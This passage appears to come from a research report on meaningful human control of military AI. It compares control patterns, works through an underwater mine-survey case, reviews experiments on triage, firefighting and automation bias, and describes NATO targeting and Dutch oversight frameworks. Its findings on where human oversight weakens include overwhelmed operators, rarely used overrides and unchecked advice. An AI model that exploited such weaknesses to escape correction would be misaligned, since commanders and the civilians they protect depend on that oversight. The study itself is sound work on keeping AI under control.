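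| P2: distributed real-time | Actions, in real time, by several humans | Distributed situation awareness and good communication | As in P1, with information for the whole team | Reliable links to the machine and between operators; manageable speed |
| P3: prior | Actions, in advance | Anticipatory awareness | Follows the plan without needing to make moral judgements | Predictable for the whole mission; no link needed |
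| P4: goal-based | Goals, in advance | Anticipatory awareness and system understanding | Plans its own actions in ways the operator can understand and predict | Foreseeable in outline; no link needed |
| P5: human-machine teaming | A joint activity, when coordination is needed | Justified team trust and readiness to step in | Teaming intelligence | Contact when needed; earlier opportunities to build trust |

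A designer can use the table to look for a pattern whose requirements the team can meet. If the team cannot meet one of them, doing very well on the others does not make up for it. For example, a Reaper crew with perfect situation awareness still cannot use P2 when the satellite link fails.

A team can also combine patterns within a single task. Van Tuijn and colleagues first designed two interfaces for a fleet of uncrewed boats. In one, the software proposed tasks for a human to select. In the other, the human set goals and could intervene only after the software had begun to act. Two naval experts tried both in a scenario that grew more urgent, and preferred different interfaces in different situations. The researchers then designed the mixed pattern, which automates much of the observation but gives people more say in decisions. Two other experts evaluated it and again preferred different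 degrees of automation at different stages. Four experts are too few to support firm conclusions, and operators may lose track of who is in control when patterns are mixed.

### When to use a higher-numbered pattern

Van Diggelen and colleagues consider no pattern inherently better than another, but they say designers need a compelling reason to use a higher-numbered one because it requires a far more sophisticated system. The four obstacles to direct control (speed, silence, poor links and large numbers) can provide such a reason. High unpredictability and risk favour lower-numbered patterns.

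The numbers are only a rough guide, however. P3 needs a more predictable environment than P4, so moving from P4 to P3 would make little sense in an unpredictable situation. The rule works better as advice to return to real-time control if possible. A mission that is unpredictable, dangerous and out of contact may have no suitable pattern, in which case the armed force should change the mission or not send the machine.

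Having many machines justifies a higher pattern only if that pattern reduces the operator's work. In *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026), a US Air Force general warned that connecting pilots to drones could overwhelm the pilots with information. Past proposals have ranged from three to eight drones for each crewed fighter. Giving the drones goals reduces the number of commands, but the pilot may still have to understand what all the drones have found.

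*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) reports more promising results from simulated disasters. Ten participants directed a drone swarm through a language model, which reduced their workload from high to low. People were still needed when conditions changed. After they flagged problems in the initial plans and gave brief corrections, the system successfully replanned in 97 percent of cases. That benefit depends on people having time to review the plan.

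Higher-numbered patterns also make responsibility harder to assign. They involve more controllers, and more varied ones, which makes it harder to single out the person responsible. Control is also less direct, which gives people more opportunity to evade responsibility.

Suppose a robot in the house search fails to report a child in a closet, and the soldiers use a stun grenade in the room. In P1, an investigator could ask what the operator saw and why they steered the robot past the closet. In P5, the soldiers could say they trusted the robot to report anyone in the room. Their commander could say the team had trained successfully, and the developers could say they had never approved the robot for homes with children. Each explanation might be partly true. The armed force can reduce this problem by deciding before the mission who judges whether trust in the robot is justified, and for which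 tasks.

### Choosing a pattern for an underwater survey

In a hypothetical case, a navy wants to check a channel for mines before a ferry evacuates civilians through it. An unarmed underwater vehicle will scan the seabed with sonar for eight hours. Once it is submerged, nobody can reach it by radio.

The planners begin by listing the moral decisions. The vehicle could injure a diver, so someone must decide how far it should stay from people. It could also disturb a wreck that contains sailors' remains. The most important decision is whether the channel is safe enough for the ferry, because an overlooked mine could kill hundreds of people. A commander can make that decision after the vehicle returns and analysts have examined its recordings. The vehicle must keep its full sonar recordings, because analysts could not find a mine that its software had missed if they had only a list of suspicious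 objects.

P1 and P2 require a link. If a long cable could provide one, the rule for choosing would favour real-time control. Here the channel is full of wrecks that would snag a cable, so the planners have a compelling reason to consider a higher pattern.

P3 fits the decisions about divers and the wreck. The planners set a minimum distance from each and instruct the vehicle to move away and surface if its sonar detects anything that might be a person. They also close the channel to divers, which makes the environment easier to predict.

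Eight hours is still a long time for a plan to stay accurate, so the planners have the vehicle surface every two hours to send data and receive new instructions. A surprise can then go uncorrected for at most two hours instead of eight. Surfacing does not by itself make surprises less likely, but the information from each stop may help the planners avoid some.

Drifting fishing nets make a fixed route impractical, so the planners use P4 for navigation only and give the vehicle the goal of scanning the whole channel. The minimum distances remain fixed instructions that no route may break. The planners now also need system understanding. In particular, they must know whether the vehicle records the places a net kept it from scanning, because an unmarked gap on the map could look like safe water.

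P5 would let the vehicle ask about situations that the plan does not cover. But it would have to surface to ask, and it would have to recognise when the interruption is justified. Current AI agents are weak at this, and the planned stops already give people regular opportunities to intervene. The planners have no compelling reason to use P5, so they choose P3 for the moral decisions and P4 for the route.

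The choice would change if the navy also wanted the vehicle to blow up any mines it found. The vehicle might mistake a gas cylinder for a mine, or fail to notice a diver nearby. The navy could avoid giving it that goal by splitting the mission in two. A person would study the recordings from the first trip, check that the area was clear and decide which object to destroy. A second vehicle would then carry a charge to that object's position.

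## Which team designs keep people in control in experiments?

The planners of the underwater survey chose their patterns by reasoning about what each one requires. Experiments can test whether people working under a pattern stay in control. Few experiments compare team designs, and most of these put civilians in simulated hospitals and fires. The researchers first had to decide what to measure.

### How researchers measure control

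The TNO chapter by van Diggelen and colleagues proposes three measures. Experienced control is how much people feel in control, which researchers can assess with questionnaires and interviews. Moral ability is whether the person deciding had enough expertise, time and situation awareness to make the right decision and understand its moral complications. Values evaluation is whether the team's behaviour matched the person's moral values. Researchers can't observe those values directly, so the chapter suggests asking team members afterwards whether they found the team's decisions ethically appropriate.

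Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, use a slightly different set and give each measure a score:

- Subjective control is the control people feel. Participants rate statements on a five-point scale, for example about time pressure or keeping an overview, and say how content they are with some of the team's decisions.
- Normative control is the ability to make the team follow rules from an outside authority, such as medical guidelines or rules of engagement. The score is the share of decisions that an expert considers compliant.
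- Moral control is the ability to make the team act on one's own moral values. Participants state their values beforehand. Each decision then scores +1 if it fits them, −1 if it conflicts with them and 0 if it has nothing to do with them, and the researchers take the average.

Moral ability has no separate score in this set, although it is the closest of these measures to what meaningful human control requires. It is measured only through the statements about time and overview, so it depends on participants' judgments of themselves. An operator with too many drones might honestly but mistakenly report having had enough time.

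Van den Bosch and colleagues call compliance with guidelines a weak measure of human control because a team can comply by coincidence. Suppose a doctor falls asleep and an AI assigns every patient as the guidelines require. The team would score 100 percent on normative control, though the doctor controlled nothing. Someone with full control may also break a guideline for a good reason. Consistent compliance over many decisions is better evidence of control, especially if the person can explain how they achieved it.

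### The pandemic-triage experiment

Van den Bosch and colleagues tried out these measures in February 2021, during the second wave of COVID-19 in the Netherlands, when many people feared hospitals would run out of beds. The 21 participants were 19 to 47 years old and had no medical background. Each played a physician who had to send patients to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home. There were three intensive-care beds and six ward beds. Patients kept arriving, got worse while they waited and could die before the participant assessed them.

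Each participant first assessed 16 patients alone. Three more rounds of 16 patients followed in random order, each with a different way of working with an AI:

- Advice: the AI shows statistics about other patients and recommends a decision, and the participant decides. This resembles TDP3.
- Division: the participant gives some patients to the AI and assesses the others. The AI returns patients whose priority is nearly equal, and alerts the participant when the right kind of bed is full.
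- Full delegation: the AI assesses every patient, using the guidelines and the values that the participant stated beforehand. This is a form of prior control, close to TDP9.

The AI in the last two designs gave each patient 1 to 3 points for the severity of their symptoms. It then added or subtracted up to one point for fitness, age, profession, gender and marital status, partly according to the participant's stated values. Patients with at least 3 points went to intensive care if a bed was free, those with at least 2 went to the ward, and the rest went home.

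Van den Bosch and colleagues give the example of a participant whose questionnaire answers favour older people, women, married people and care workers. A single, 28-year-old male librarian with moderate symptoms and low fitness gets 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 points, so the AI sends him home. A married, 62-year-old nurse with the same symptoms and fitness gets 2 + 0.6 = 2.6 points and a bed on the ward.

The designs made no significant difference to how much control participants felt they had (χ² = 6.17, N = 19) or how content they were with the decisions (χ² = 3.74, N = 21). Van den Bosch and colleagues still write in their abstract that participants could exercise more control with advice and division. The results on guidelines support this claim better than the participants' ratings do.

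Compliance with the guidelines differed between designs (F = 18.79, p < 0.05; chance alone would produce differences this large less than one time in twenty). It was highest with division, followed by advice. With full delegation, it was not significantly better than when participants worked alone. More of the simulated patients also survived with advice and division than with full delegation. Overall, only 54 percent of decisions complied, largely because there were too few beds to give everyone the care the guidelines prescribed.

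Under full delegation, participants reported a lower moral load than in any other round (χ² = 9.44, p < 0.05). Moral load is the effort of considering and applying moral principles. The researchers measured it with statements about feeling responsible for the patients, facing inconclusive guidelines, and making choices that felt uncomfortable or that participants would be reluctant to make in real life. Participants also liked the task least in this design, and several told the experimenter they felt less involved.

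A lower moral load could be good, since military operators can suffer lasting distress from their decisions. But it is worrying if the load falls because people no longer regard the decisions as theirs. The questionnaire combines responsibility and discomfort in one score, so it is hard to tell whether people felt less discomfort or less responsibility.

The measure of moral control failed, as average scores ranged from −0.22 to 0.12 and did not differ significantly from zero or from each other. Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect that direct questions about age or marital status did not make participants think deeply enough about their values. The scoring may also be at fault, because the AI's decisions under full delegation scored −0.14 even though its formula included the participant's stated values. Severity probably mattered so much more than the social factors that the scoring could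 not detect their influence.

The poor compliance with guidelines under full delegation also has more than one explanation. Van den Bosch and colleagues attribute it to the lack of human influence during the task, but the AI's formula also could not plan ahead. Some participants sent a very ill but fit patient to the ward to keep an intensive-care bed free for worse cases they expected later. An AI that could plan like this might have complied better without giving participants any more control, so compliance is not a reliable measure of control.

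The procedure adds to the uncertainty. All participants worked alone first, so some of their later improvement may come from practice. The expert, an experienced ambulance nurse, judged each patient separately without knowing how many beds were free. Saving a bed for a later patient could therefore count as a violation, even if it helped the patients as a group.

### Explanations under time pressure

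Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, used an earlier version of the same task with seven health professionals, who thought aloud while they worked and gave interviews afterwards. They rated the scenario's realism at about 76 out of 100. The team designs were much the same, except that in the division design the AI proposed who should assess which patient, and the professional could overrule it.

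The AI could show its confidence, the features of the patient that had mattered most, or the reasons for choosing one option over another. In the interviews, all the professionals called these explanations useful, but they hardly used them during the task. One said of the full-delegation round, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients". They most often asked for an explanation when the AI's decision differed from their own.

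This is a problem for designers who rely on explanations to prevent blind trust, because people who already trust the AI have little reason to read them. When the AI disagreed with them in the advice round, many of the professionals took this as a sign to change their decision, because they assumed its advice represented what doctors in general would do. "All those other doctors probably know best", one remarked. But van der Waa and colleagues had based the advice on the choices of ten non-experts.

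The professionals felt they had enough control when the AI only advised them. When patients were divided between them and the AI, five of them found it hard to keep an overview, because every bed the AI filled was one they could no longer use. They valued the option to overrule the AI, but three said that watching it while caring for their own patients was often too much. Under full delegation, they felt neither in control nor responsible. The AI applied values they had given it through a questionnaire, but none of them experienced the questionnaire as a way to exercise control.

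That finding matters for the tracing condition because someone who gave instructions but does not feel responsible for the result may not accept that they are answerable for it. However, the professionals had only answered four questions about age, profession, gender and family. A commander who spends weeks in simulation preparing one of Devitt's directives might feel more responsible, but no experiment here tested such preparation.

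People can feel more responsible when they work with an AI than with another person. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants rated their own responsibility after a moral failure at an average of 47.81 with an AI partner and 40.81 with a human partner. Perhaps people take on more responsibility when their partner cannot bear any, as long as they themselves have a real part in the work, which the health professionals under full delegation did not have.

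### An AI that chooses who decides

In the triage designs with a human in charge, the human has too much to do. *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) tested a design in which the AI estimates how morally sensitive each decision is and hands only the more sensitive ones to the human. The design resembles TDP10, but the human can also take any decision back from the AI or return it.

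The 72 participants, most of them aged 25 to 34 with a master's degree, supervised an AI that searched a burning office building in a simple computer game. Each did this twice, for up to 15 minutes at a time. They faced questions such as whether to send in firefighters for a critically injured victim, or whether to put out a fire before moving someone.

To estimate moral sensitivity, Verhagen and colleagues asked firefighters which features of a situation matter, and then had 54 people rate example situations. From the ratings they calculated formulas with a scale from 0 to 6. One formula covers the decision to send in a firefighter when the building is too hot and the victim is far from the source of the fire:

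Sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × minutes until the building may collapse

With 40 minutes left, the sensitivity is 4.47. In the survey, people started to feel uncomfortable with an AI deciding when sensitivity reached about 4.2, so Verhagen and colleagues treated 4.2 as the appropriate point for a handover. They built one AI that handed over decisions above 3.5 and another that handed them over only above 5.0. At 4.47, the first would hand the decision to the human and the second would decide by itself. Over a whole task, the first AI gave 70.62 percent of decisions to the human and the second gave 18.58 percent.

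The researchers scored control in five parts. Participants rated how well they could exercise control, for example whether they had enough time, and how morally responsible they and the AI were. Each task paused twice for questions about the situation and about the AI's behaviour. The software also recorded whether participants took over the right decisions. The lowest of the five scores became the participant's overall score, which is sensible because understanding the fire does not help someone who has no time to act. The questions about the situation also come closer to testing moral ability than anything in the triage experiments.

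Control averaged 50.58 percent with the AI that handed over more decisions and 46.90 percent with the other. The difference was statistically significant (F = 4.98, p < 0.05) but small, given that the human received almost four times as many decisions. Some of the difference may come from the scoring. With the more autonomous AI, participants lost points if they failed to take over decisions between 4.2 and 5.0, which the other AI handed over anyway.

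But with the AI that handed over more decisions, lack of time or overview was more often the weakest part of a participant's score (26 percent of cases, against 12 percent with the other AI). Across both AIs, the most common weak point was understanding the AI, at 39 percent. This is discouraging for P4, where the human depends on understanding the system after launch.

The most worrying finding is that participants took over only about 27 percent of the decisions between 4.2 and 5.0 that the more autonomous AI had not handed to them. The threshold of 4.2 is debatable, since it reflects what made people uncomfortable and not what was morally right. But these participants knew they could intervene, supervised only one AI and had to stay alert for only 15 minutes. Designers should not assume that operators will use an override just because it exists.

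Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer being more involved to giving the AI more autonomy. Participants did trust the less autonomous AI more on moral matters and overrode its allocations less often. Their stated preferences are weaker evidence, because only 38 of the 72 noticed any difference between the two AIs, and 22 of those preferred the less autonomous one. Almost half noticed no difference, even though they made most of the decisions with one AI and fewer than a fifth with the other.

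Explanations worked somewhat better here than in the triage task, at least when they described possible consequences. Some participants saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option, some saw how much each feature had contributed to the AI's estimate, and others saw no extra information. Those who saw the consequences took more decisions back from the AI, and the number grew as moral sensitivity rose. The effect was small, and the overall control score did not rise significantly. Even so, it suggests that explaining what is at stake helps a busy operator more than explaining how the AI reached its estimate.

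### Wrong advice and correct advice

When an AI advises and a human decides, the human may rely on the advice more than its accuracy warrants (automation bias) or reject it even when it is more reliable than their own judgement (algorithm aversion). Either error can kill people in war. In 1988, for example, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress.

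Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 to find out whether military training protects against these errors. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. To match the cadets, all 702 had attended university and were 25 or younger.

Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. They had seven or ten seconds, and some of the features were partly or fully hidden. After they answered, an AI or a human analyst usually gave a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep or change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing.

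Kahn and colleagues looked at AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of rounds, and the public did so in 9.0 percent (χ² = 13.54, p < 0.001). These figures include rounds in which the advice was correct. For wrong advice alone, a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, trust in AI, knowledge of AI and skill in the practice rounds gives these estimates:

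| Group | Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets | 8.3 percent | 4.4 to 12.1 percent |
| Comparable public | 18.2 percent | 15.0 to 21.3 percent |

Cadets changed their answer nearly twice as often when the instructions said that the adviser, whether AI or human, had been extensively tested. This information made almost no difference in the public group.

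Algorithm aversion was about the same among cadets (44.4 percent) and the public (45.1 percent). Kahn and colleagues had expected cadets to be less averse. They conclude that whatever makes cadets less likely to follow bad advice does not make them more willing to follow good advice.

The aversion figure, though, seems to include rounds in which the AI merely agreed with the participant's first answer. A participant who was already right and received correct advice would then count as averse despite having no reason to change their answer. Each participant had five easier rounds, and about 45 percent of all rounds came with AI advice, which gives roughly 1,580 easier rounds with advice for the public and 520 for the cadets. Kahn and colleagues analysed nearly the same numbers, 1,592 and 516. If they did include rounds with agreement, the true aversion rate is lower than 45 percent, and the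 similarity between the groups is hard to interpret.

The study also cannot show that training caused the difference in automation bias, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. West Point selects its students, and the cadets knew more about AI and more often studied technical subjects than the public group. They scored 77 percent in the practice rounds, against 52 percent for the public. The cadets also took the test three years later, after chatbots had become part of everyday life. The model adjusts for some of these differences, but it cannot separate the effect of military education from the other differences between a cadet in 2025 and a student in 2022.

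*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a much higher rate of deference. In its first experiment, 135 people saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to remember whether it had shown enemies, listen to a robot's opinion, answer again and decide whether to fire a missile. The robot said that it could make mistakes, but it actually agreed or disagreed at random.

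When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent, not much better than chance. Those who changed their minds were no more confident afterwards than before. Participants were more likely to change their minds if they considered the robot intelligent, but it made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen.

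The two studies count deference differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable. The gap probably arises mainly because the cadets could check the advice against the aircraft in front of them, whereas participants in Holbrook and colleagues' study could check it only against their own memory. Someone who is unsure can reasonably defer to a partner who may have seen better, but this becomes dangerous when they have no way to learn how reliable the partner is. In a military team where software advises and an officer decides, the officer's independent access to the evidence is therefore at least as important as the formal authority to reject the advice.

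### From simulated tasks to combat

*What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) covers 54 experiments. Only seven concern aviation, the military or space, and ten concern games. TNO's virtual-reality trial put soldiers in a military mission but did not compare team designs. Evidence about control in combat therefore has to come mostly from other settings.

Triage resembles combat in that people have to decide quickly who may live, resources are scarce, and the rules do not settle every case. But the doctor's aim is to save the patient, and patients do not disguise their symptoms to mislead the AI, whereas an enemy has good reason to deceive it. Military decisions also pass through a chain of command, while the triage and firefighting studies each examined one person with one AI.

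Mistakes had only minor consequences in all of these tasks. In the firefighting game, virtual firefighters turned back automatically when a participant sent them somewhere too dangerous. Real danger might make people more careful, or it might make them follow whatever the machine recommends. Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not model real military targeting.

The sessions were too short to show the effect of habit. An operator who has used a reliable system for six months may check it less than someone who first used it that morning. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. The laboratory rates could therefore be too low for a system that works well, even if soldiers are better trained than the participants were.

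Results that reflect limits of human attention and motivation should transfer to combat better than others. People under time pressure skipped explanations, seldom overrode a machine that seemed to be doing fine, and felt less responsible once it made all the decisions. Combat is more likely to worsen these limits than to remove them. The advantage of dividing the work over delegating all of it is less certain, because it came from a comparison with a crude formula, and a current AI agent could probably plan ahead as the best participants did.

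When a team has time to check the machine's advice, the experiments support a design in which the human decides and can see the evidence separately. They offer no proven solution for teams without that time. Dividing the work reduced the number of decisions but made it harder to keep an overview, and the firefighting AI that handed over fewer decisions left people passive.

An armed force could learn more by testing its own operators over weeks with the system they will use. It could plant occasional errors in the machine's output and record how many the operators catch. The test should include missing alerts as well as false ones. Kahn and colleagues could measure only the errors people make by following wrong advice, not those they make by failing to act when the machine overlooks something. The second kind may be more dangerous in P5, where people take the lack of an alert to mean that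 all is well.

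## What must commands and targeting staffs do to keep operators in control?

In most of the experiments, one person worked with one AI on questions the researchers had prepared. In an armed force, planners, analysts, lawyers and engineers determine what reaches the operator's screen, how much time there is to decide and what the operator may refuse. A command can therefore choose a sensible control pattern and still leave its operators with little control if decisions elsewhere in the organisation undermine it.

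### How a decision to strike passes through a command

*The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020), an infographic by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), depicts the launch of a weapon as the tip of an iceberg. The decisions that led to the launch lie below the waterline, with those of the political leadership at the bottom and three levels of command in between. Strategic command turns the political aim into military objectives, operational command turns those into concrete tasks, and tactical command directs the units and weapons that carry them out.

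Legal duties apply at every level. Political leaders must respect the UN Charter, which forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defence. Below them, every objective and target must comply with international humanitarian law, the mission's mandate and the rules of engagement, which are orders about when a military may use force. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary. The advisers' influence depends partly on their training and on the military culture.

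NATO's targeting process has six phases. A staff might apply them to an enemy radar truck as follows:

1. The commander sets objectives and gives guidance, for example that aircraft must be able to cross the region safely by Friday.
2. Staff develop targets. They establish that the truck carries a military radar, where it is and what stands around it.
3. Staff analyse capabilities by comparing the weapons that could disable the truck and the damage each would do nearby.
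4. The commander decides to attack the truck and assigns a unit.
5. The unit plans its mission and carries it out.
6. Staff assess the result, which may lead to new targets or new guidance.

The operator comes in at the fifth phase. By then, others have concluded that the truck is a radar, that destroying it is worth the risk, and that a certain weapon is suitable. An operator who sees a child beside the truck can still call off the attack. But if the analysts mistook a television van for a radar truck, the operator may have no way to find out.

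When staff discover a target too late for this deliberate process, they use dynamic targeting. UNIDIR's infographic describes it as largely the same steps done in less time, which leaves less room for rigorous analysis. Decision-support systems are especially attractive under this time pressure because they can assemble information quickly, but their mistakes are also harder to catch. The infographic does not cover self-defence or direct contact between opposing forces, where targets emerge during the operation and there may be almost no process to rely on.

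In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) argued that any analysis of human control should begin with the targeting process, because that is where people exercise control. In *NATO's Targeting Process*, Roorda (2015) concluded that armed forces may lawfully use autonomous weapons in many situations if they follow similar steps and people still decide when and how to use each weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, by contrast, doubted that present procedures were enough.

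In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, also criticizes the language of loops. DiNapoli argues that it ignores what people do earlier in the process and encourages policymakers to add a person at the end and consider the problem solved. The language is also ambiguous, because a driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop includes steering, but only on the loop if it covers just speed and distance. DiNapoli wants the Department of Defense to adopt meaningful human control as its standard for targeting instead, and finds a gap in the regulation of AI for target development, the second phase above, where an error can affect everything that follows.

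The wider view is also dangerous because an armed force could cite the hundreds of people who took part in a targeting process as proof of human control, even if none of them had properly considered this truck.

### The problem of many hands

With so many contributors, a targeting process is very susceptible to the problem of many hands.

Suppose that on Monday an analyst photographs the radar truck alone in a field. On Tuesday a lawyer finds from the photograph that the attack is lawful, and on Wednesday the commander approves it. On Thursday a field hospital sets up next to the truck. An officer who deals with aid agencies enters the hospital's location in a database that the targeting staff do not use. On Friday an operator fires through cloud at the approved coordinates.

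Nobody was obviously reckless. The people who ordered the attack did not know about the hospital, and the officer who did was unaware of the attack. The armed force as a whole had the information it needed, but its behaviour did not respond to that information, so the tracking condition fails. The tracing condition is also in doubt, unless the commander understood that a four-day-old photograph could mislead everyone.

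Blaming someone generally requires that they were capable of acting responsibly, contributed to the outcome and did something wrong. It is hard to find anyone here who clearly meets all three conditions. Accountability requires less: people must explain their conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliament, which can question them, judge their answers and sometimes impose consequences. An inquiry could ask all five people for an explanation without blaming any of them, and would probably discover the separate databases. If no one asks, the operator is likely to end up in the moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure of the whole organisation.

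Accountability can break down in three ways once machines are involved. The machine may keep no retrievable record. The operator may lack the skill to interpret the record. Or the record and the skill may both exist, but no institution demands an explanation.

How much extra checks help prevent an error like Friday's depends on what the checkers can see. If three reviewers work independently and each catches 80 percent of errors, all three will miss an error only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 percent of the time. But if they all rely on Monday's photograph, they will all miss the hospital. Extra reviewers may even do harm if each checks less carefully because the other two are also checking.

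A command would gain more from giving reviewers different sources and setting an expiry time for every approval. If the lawyer's approval had lapsed after 24 hours, someone would have had to look at the field again before Friday. The command also needs to name one person who can cancel the attack at any point, and to tell people like the liaison officer who that is.

### TNO's feedback loop

Two Dutch designs try to organise control across a whole armed force. TNO presented the first at an international summit on military AI in 2023. Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven (2023), in *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI*, set out the procedure, and Heijnen and colleagues worked it out in more detail. They call it a socio-technological (or socio-technical) feedback loop. It consists of four loops, each of which sets the terms for the faster ones inside it:

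- In the governance loop, legislators, lawyers and policymakers set the laws and principles for military AI. Heijnen and colleagues observe that committees and debates on these questions are often one-time exercises.
- In the design loop, the people involved decide what the humans and the machine will each do, and turn values into requirements. For example, "safety" might become a requirement that the machine warn its operator of danger, with a definition of danger that the machine can apply.
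- In the development loop, engineers build the system and the armed force prepares the organisation that will use it, including its training. Testers then check the people and the machine together. Developers should not settle by themselves how a moral value affects the machine's behaviour.
- In the operation loop, people decide whether to use the system on a particular mission, set its limits and goals, and use it.

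Information about incidents in operation also flows back, and can lead to better training, a different design or, over a longer time, a change in the law. For the automatic guns at the gate of the military base, this would mean a weapon review and training before use, and continuous monitoring of incidents afterwards.

Heijnen and colleagues think designers and critics neglect the period between development and use, when a unit has to adapt a general system to one place and task. This work includes setting constraints and giving the crew exercises for the specific mission. Existing methods offer little support for it, and a unit under pressure could easily do no more than load the default settings.

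Elands and colleagues describe how a new system would gain approval. The process starts with a team that has the authority to decide. The government would probably choose its members, who might include lawyers, legislators, ethicists, soldiers, engineers and non-governmental organisations. The team assesses the risk of unintentional harm from one system in one setting, then states the mission's goals and the values at stake.

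Next, the team decides whether the machine needs a harm model, which represents those goals and values in a form the machine can use. Simple rules may be enough for a predictable system such as the Goalkeeper naval gun. A machine that has to act by itself in a complex, fast-moving situation would need a mathematical model. The team then tests the system, for example in simulation, to see whether it interprets its surroundings correctly and keeps harm below an acceptable level in many situations. If the team finds that people have meaningful control, it approves the system for that mission and rechecks it periodically.

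This would change the rules of engagement, which currently state constraints, such as what a unit may not attack. Elands and colleagues also want the values behind an operation made explicit in relation to its goals, and consider this the legislator's job. That would spare the unit carrying out the mission from bearing the full responsibility for weighing those values. Article 36's objection about proportionality is the obstacle, because a mathematical harm model requires a number for the point at which civilian harm outweighs military advantage. Even if a legislature agreed on a number, it might prefer not to publish it.

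Operators also have to practise with the particular system they will use, and Heijnen and colleagues add training that prepares soldiers for traumatic experiences. They list 15 methods and functions that an armed force could use to exercise control, 11 of which take more than a day to affect behaviour. Only two work within ten seconds, taking over the machine remotely and adjusting its level of automation, so an operator with that little time depends mostly on what other people did days or years earlier.

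A scenario by Elands and colleagues illustrates this dependence. Villagers are fleeing from insurgents towards a UN compound while dozens of small drones carrying grenades approach it. The commander has to shoot down the drones but spare those above the villagers, since an exploding grenade could kill people below. An observation drone shows the commander where the villagers are, but then its picture disappears. The commander can keep firing without seeing where the villagers are, stop firing, or switch the counter-drone system to automatic. The system still receives data from the observation drone and will not attack drones above people, but it is less accurate than a skilled operator.

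The commander switches to automatic, which is reasonable only because of work other people did beforehand. Designers built in the rule about people on the ground, testers measured the system's accuracy, and trainers presumably taught the commander about both.

According to Elands and colleagues, the operator must take over if a situation goes beyond what the system's models cover. The scenario also shows a weakness in this fallback. The commander handed over control because the operational picture was lost, so taking control back would mean firing without it. A command that plans to rely on a human as the fallback should check whether an event the system can't handle could also leave the human unable to see the situation.

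The loop is still largely a proposal, and parts of it may be hard to carry out. Elands and colleagues concede that no established body can judge whether a team represents everyone it should. Heijnen and colleagues expect some participants to lack time or money, and others to fear losing their independence. People also struggle to put their values into words, because much moral judgement is intuitive. The periodic checks matter because, with these problems, a first version will almost certainly leave something out.

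### The Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework

TNO's design concentrates on what an armed force does before it uses a system. The other Dutch design, the Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework, gives equal attention to what happens during and after use. It divides control into three layers. The technical layer is the weapon, the socio-technical layer consists of the people who use it, and the governance layer consists of the institutions that supervise those people. Crossing these with three phases gives nine blocks, each of which needs some means of control. For ordinary weapons, the Dutch armed forces have something in every block:

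| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Mandate from the UN or NATO | The targeting process | Evaluation for parliament; sometimes another review five years later |
| Socio-technical | Rules of engagement, command relationships, area of responsibility | Forward air controller, who can apply different levels of control over a weapon's release | Report on each use of a weapon, sent through the military police to the public prosecutor |
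| Technical | Setting of the weapon's control status | Guidance of some missiles in flight; nothing for most weapons once launched | Assessment of the damage |

The blocks depend on one another. The mandate shapes the rules of engagement, which limit how a unit may set its weapons. After an attack, the damage assessment feeds into the unit's report, which should feed into the evaluation for parliament.

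Autonomous weapons leave two gaps. In the socio-technical layer, people set the weapon's goal, but the weapon selects the means, and no one can control its specific actions during use. In the governance layer, no independent institution oversees the weapon while it operates. The targeting process occupies that block in the table, but the military runs it. If soldiers break the rules, a military court can hold them accountable only afterwards.

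The first of these gaps follows partly from the definition of autonomy, and someone who thinks prior control can be sufficient might not call it a gap. Most ordinary weapons are also beyond control once launched, but the user of an ordinary missile generally knows what it is aimed at, so there are fewer later actions that anyone would want to control. The gap is more serious when more decisions are left to the weapon after launch.

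The lack of independent oversight is harder to dismiss, because it affects every weapon in the table. An outside observer who had to approve each strike would be as short of time as the operators. But the observer could watch for signs that control is failing, such as a sharp fall in the time reviewers spend on each target or in the share of targets they reject. The armed force and the observer could agree beforehand how far these figures can fall before operations must pause.

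A later version of the framework adds a way to monitor a machine whose inner workings nobody can follow. Before the mission, people translate their values into requirements on the machine's inputs and outputs. To protect civilians, for example, they might require that a drone never release a weapon within 200 metres of a person it has detected. An observer can check this without understanding the software, but the check would not reveal people the drone failed to detect.

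Under the framework, training must give operators three abilities. Before use, they must know what the weapon can and cannot do and be able to set suitable limits. During use, they must understand what it is doing. Afterwards, they must be able to examine its behaviour and explain their part in it. Military training covers the first two abilities more naturally than the third, which requires operators to read the weapon's records and answer questions about a decision they may have made in seconds.

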